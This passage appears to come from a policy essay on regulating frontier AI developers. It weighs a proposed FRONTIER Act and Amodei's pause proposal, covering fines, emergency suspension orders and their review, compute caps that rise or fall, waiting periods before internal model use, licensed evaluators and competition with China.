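Checks also need penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating. In the earlier example of a company that gains $2 billion by releasing a model early, the fine had to exceed $4 billion. At the bill's ordinary maximum of $1 million a day, fines for a single violation would take about 11 years to reach that amount. At $10 million a day, the maximum for defying an emergency order, they would take 400 days. Large companies might choose to pay the ordinary fine rather than comply. The emergency rules are a stronger deterrent because they also include up to 10 years in prison for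 willful violations.

### What an agency can stop, and who can overrule it

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such a risk is a present or impending one that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. An order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order through distillation.

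| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem |
| By day 10 | The developer may ask for a hearing |
| Within 30 days of the request | The Secretary decides, and the government has to show adequate evidence |
| Day 45 at the latest | The provisional order lapses or a final order replaces it |
| After a final order | The developer can sue, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it |
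| 90 days after a final order | It lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding |

Freedom Bunker reports Le Pogam's second objection, that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. An official might use that power to punish a company that criticized the government, or help its competitor.

The bill's time limits partly address the risk of abuse. The Secretary would also have to give written reasons, tell Congress about each order within three days and publish final orders. No other federal official, including the president, could use another route to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But the official who issues the order would also decide the hearing or appoint the person who conducts it, and courts could not intervene before a final order except on constitutional claims. A hostile Secretary could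 therefore stop a company on weak evidence for up to 45 days, about as long as Anthropic's voluntary delay. Letting a judge review the order within two weeks would reduce this danger with little loss of safety.

Officials can also misuse the power by failing to use it when they should. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary only has to consider an order. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish reasons for refusing one, and no other official can act on the same grounds, so a refusal would be final. Under an administration that opposes slowing AI, this may be the more likely failure. Inaction could also weaken voluntary restraint, because a company could cite it as a sign that its model was safe.

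A fixed compute cap leaves officials less room for either kind of abuse, because the same limit applies to friendly and hostile companies. But it can't stop a dangerous model trained with less compute than the cap allows, so a law probably needs both.

### When the limit goes up or down

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but never lower it. This protects small developers from an agency that keeps widening its reach, but the law would gradually stop covering dangerous models. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. The law would then no longer cover it, and only Congress could change that.

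Amodei's waiting period has the opposite bias, since the agency could extend it. A limit that can be either tightened or loosened is better suited to a technology this unpredictable, as long as the law specifies what justifies a change. One good reason to raise a particular developer's cap is that independent evaluators have found its safeguards adequate for larger models. Safety work could then earn a developer a higher cap, which would help the limit reinforce voluntary restraint. The agency would need to publish the evaluators' reasons, because otherwise it could grant exceptions as favors.

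A company's claim that its rivals are catching up is a poor reason to loosen the limit, but the government can't ignore foreign rivals altogether. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. A US limit would therefore probably have to work for some time without a Chinese one.

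Amodei answers that American companies are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead, and that controls on chips and on remote access to data centers can protect the lead. A wait of 60 to 90 days is shorter than that lead, but it would apply to every major new model. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. With a 90-day wait, its researchers would have had to keep using older models while newer ones sat unused. The waits wouldn't simply add up, because the researchers would have kept working, but they would have lost some speed. METR attributes roughly 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, so the loss could be considerable.

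Some of that time would also protect the lead. If a Chinese developer stole the weights of the best American model, the lead would disappear at once. Anthropic is using its current delay partly to prevent such a theft. A law could let the agency loosen the limit if foreign developers came within, say, three months of the frontier. The agency would have to make that decision itself, using published evidence, because a company that judged for itself would have the same excuse that rival clauses already provide.

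### One combined design

A law built from the better options above would have these parts:

- A cap covers all the compute that goes into a model, including reinforcement learning and generated training data. It falls each year on a published schedule, and an agency can adjust it in either direction within set bounds.
- Companies wait 60 days before a more capable model helps to build its successor, except for safety work.
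- The law is a minimum. Any preemption ends after three years, and obeying the law doesn't protect a company from lawsuits.
- The agency assigns licensed evaluators to each company and pays them from a levy. They check compute records as well as safeguards.
- The agency can suspend a dangerous model. A judge reviews each order within two weeks, and the agency publishes its reasons when it refuses to act.
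- Companies can register stricter promises, including conditional ones, with an antitrust exemption. They give 60 days' notice before weakening any of them.
- Fines exceed what a company could expect to gain by cheating.

Suppose the cap starts at 10^27 FLOP and falls by two-thirds each year. A cautious firm plans a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and already waits 14 days and hosts evaluators. A reckless firm plans a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP and does neither.

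| | Cautious firm | Reckless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No change at first; the cap reaches its planned size after about eight months | Has to cut its run by two-thirds immediately |
| Internal use | Waits 46 days longer than it does now | Waits 60 days longer |
| Evaluators | Pays the levy and no longer chooses who examines it | Pays the levy, and also has to build the records and safeguards it lacks |
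| Lawsuits | Keeps its present liability, with audits to show that it took care | Keeps its present liability, with audits that may help people sue it |
| Competition | Domestic rivals can't overtake it with a much larger run | Loses the advantage of spending more on compute |

The cautious firm gives up some speed and a good deal of secrecy. During the first three months, it could also enlarge its planned run by half, to 7.5 × 10^26, and stay under the cap. That increase would be displacement, but if the firm had registered 5 × 10^26 as its own limit, it would have to announce the change 60 days in advance. The gap between its planned run and the cap would also soon close as the cap fell.

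The reckless firm loses far more under the cap, so it has more reason to cheat or to leave. Moving its training to another country would be hardest to prevent. The law could reduce the incentive to move by applying the cap to any model sold in the United States, wherever the company trained it. Inspectors would then depend on foreign governments to let them in.
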